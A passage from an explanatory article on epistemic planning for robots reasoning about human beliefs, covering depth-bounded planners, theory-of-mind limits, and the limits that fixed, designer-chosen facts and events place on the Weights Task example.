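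The base also handles changes of belief poorly. In the example with the balls, the human starts with no belief about where the black ball is. If she had believed it was in box 1, watching the robot move it to box 2 would have added "in box 2" without removing "in box 1". Lorini and Romero recognise that an update can make a base inconsistent with the common ground, and leave fixing this to later work.

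### Limiting the depth

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes a planner that lets a robot reason only about beliefs nested up to some depth b. After each event, the planner replaces the model with the smallest one that satisfies the same formulas up to depth b. Any plan it finds is correct, and it finds one whenever depth b is enough. By raising b step by step, it can eventually solve any task that has a solution.

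In the worst case, planning time grows with the depth bound b as a tower of b + 1 exponentials, though planning is more manageable if the numbers of agents and facts stay small. Preconditions also use up depth. If a plan contains five honest statements, each requiring the speaker to know something, and the goal is a second-order belief, the planner may need to start with depth 5 + 2 = 7 to be sure of the result.

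A low limit on the order of knowledge can make a robot miss exactly the misunderstandings it should catch. When the robot couldn't tell whether the human had noticed someone removing the box from its camera, their knowledge fell short of common knowledge only at the third order. With b = 2, the planner can't distinguish that situation from common knowledge, so the robot has no reason to say "I can see the scale now".

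Depth may not be the main source of the difficulty. The million worlds in the example with twenty blocks came from first-order uncertainty about where the blocks were. The logician Jakub Szymanik and his co-authors model reasoning about other minds as updating beliefs about beliefs, and they likewise argue that the order of this reasoning might not be what makes it intractable.

A depth limit can also describe the human instead of the robot. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) give each agent a maximum order of theory of mind and count only switches from one person's point of view to another's toward that limit. They cite experiments in which people were slower and made more mistakes when reasoning about someone else than about themselves or a mechanical balance scale. With such a model, a robot could predict that a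 listener will miss the point of a remark about what a third person thinks she knows. But the logic still assumes that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, so the human in the model still knows the purple block's weight.

Other systems save time by restricting what they can express. The simplest visibility logics, for example, cannot express that an agent knows one of two things is true without knowing which.

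### What someone has to decide in advance

Faster algorithms would not solve another problem, which is that a designer has to choose all the facts, agents and actions before the robot meets the human. Briglia and colleagues' definition of a planning task is typical, and it starts with fixed sets of all three.

In the Weights Task, a designer could easily leave the right answer out of the model. The standard model allows no block to weigh more than 50 grams, but the Fibonacci pattern puts the sixth block at 80 grams. If the designer gives the sixth block the same five options, the right answer is false in every world, and a robot that accepts it has no possible worlds left.

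Missing events cause similar errors. Suppose the human's sleeve rests on one pan and the scale tips. If the model has no event for this, the robot can explain the tip only by the weights of the blocks. An evidence model would let it keep conflicting readings, but it still couldn't consider the right explanation. The designer could add a "something else happened" event, which would stop the robot from drawing a false conclusion, but the robot still wouldn't know what to look for.

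Adding more possibilities increases the amount of computation again. Five extra yes/no facts, such as whether a sleeve is touching the left pan, turn the 3,125 worlds of the Weights Task into 100,000. A first-order language, with variables for objects, lets the designer describe lifting once instead of separately for every block. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* shows that planning in such a language stays decidable with a single agent, or when preconditions don't mention knowledge. The designer must still think to include facts such as whether a sleeve is touching the pan. Lorini and Romero suggest using machine learning to fill a robot's belief base from experience, including its beliefs about other people's minds, but they haven't built this.

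The designer also has to decide which events each person can tell apart. Conditional links represent who is looking, but people looking at the same thing can still differ in what they can distinguish. A colour-blind participant may watch the robot lift the red block and be unable to tell whether it was the red or the green one. If the event model has no link between those two events for her, the robot will conclude that she knows which block it lifted. Her later mistakes might reveal the error, but product update changes only the Kripke model, not the event model, so the robot would keep making the same mistake about her.
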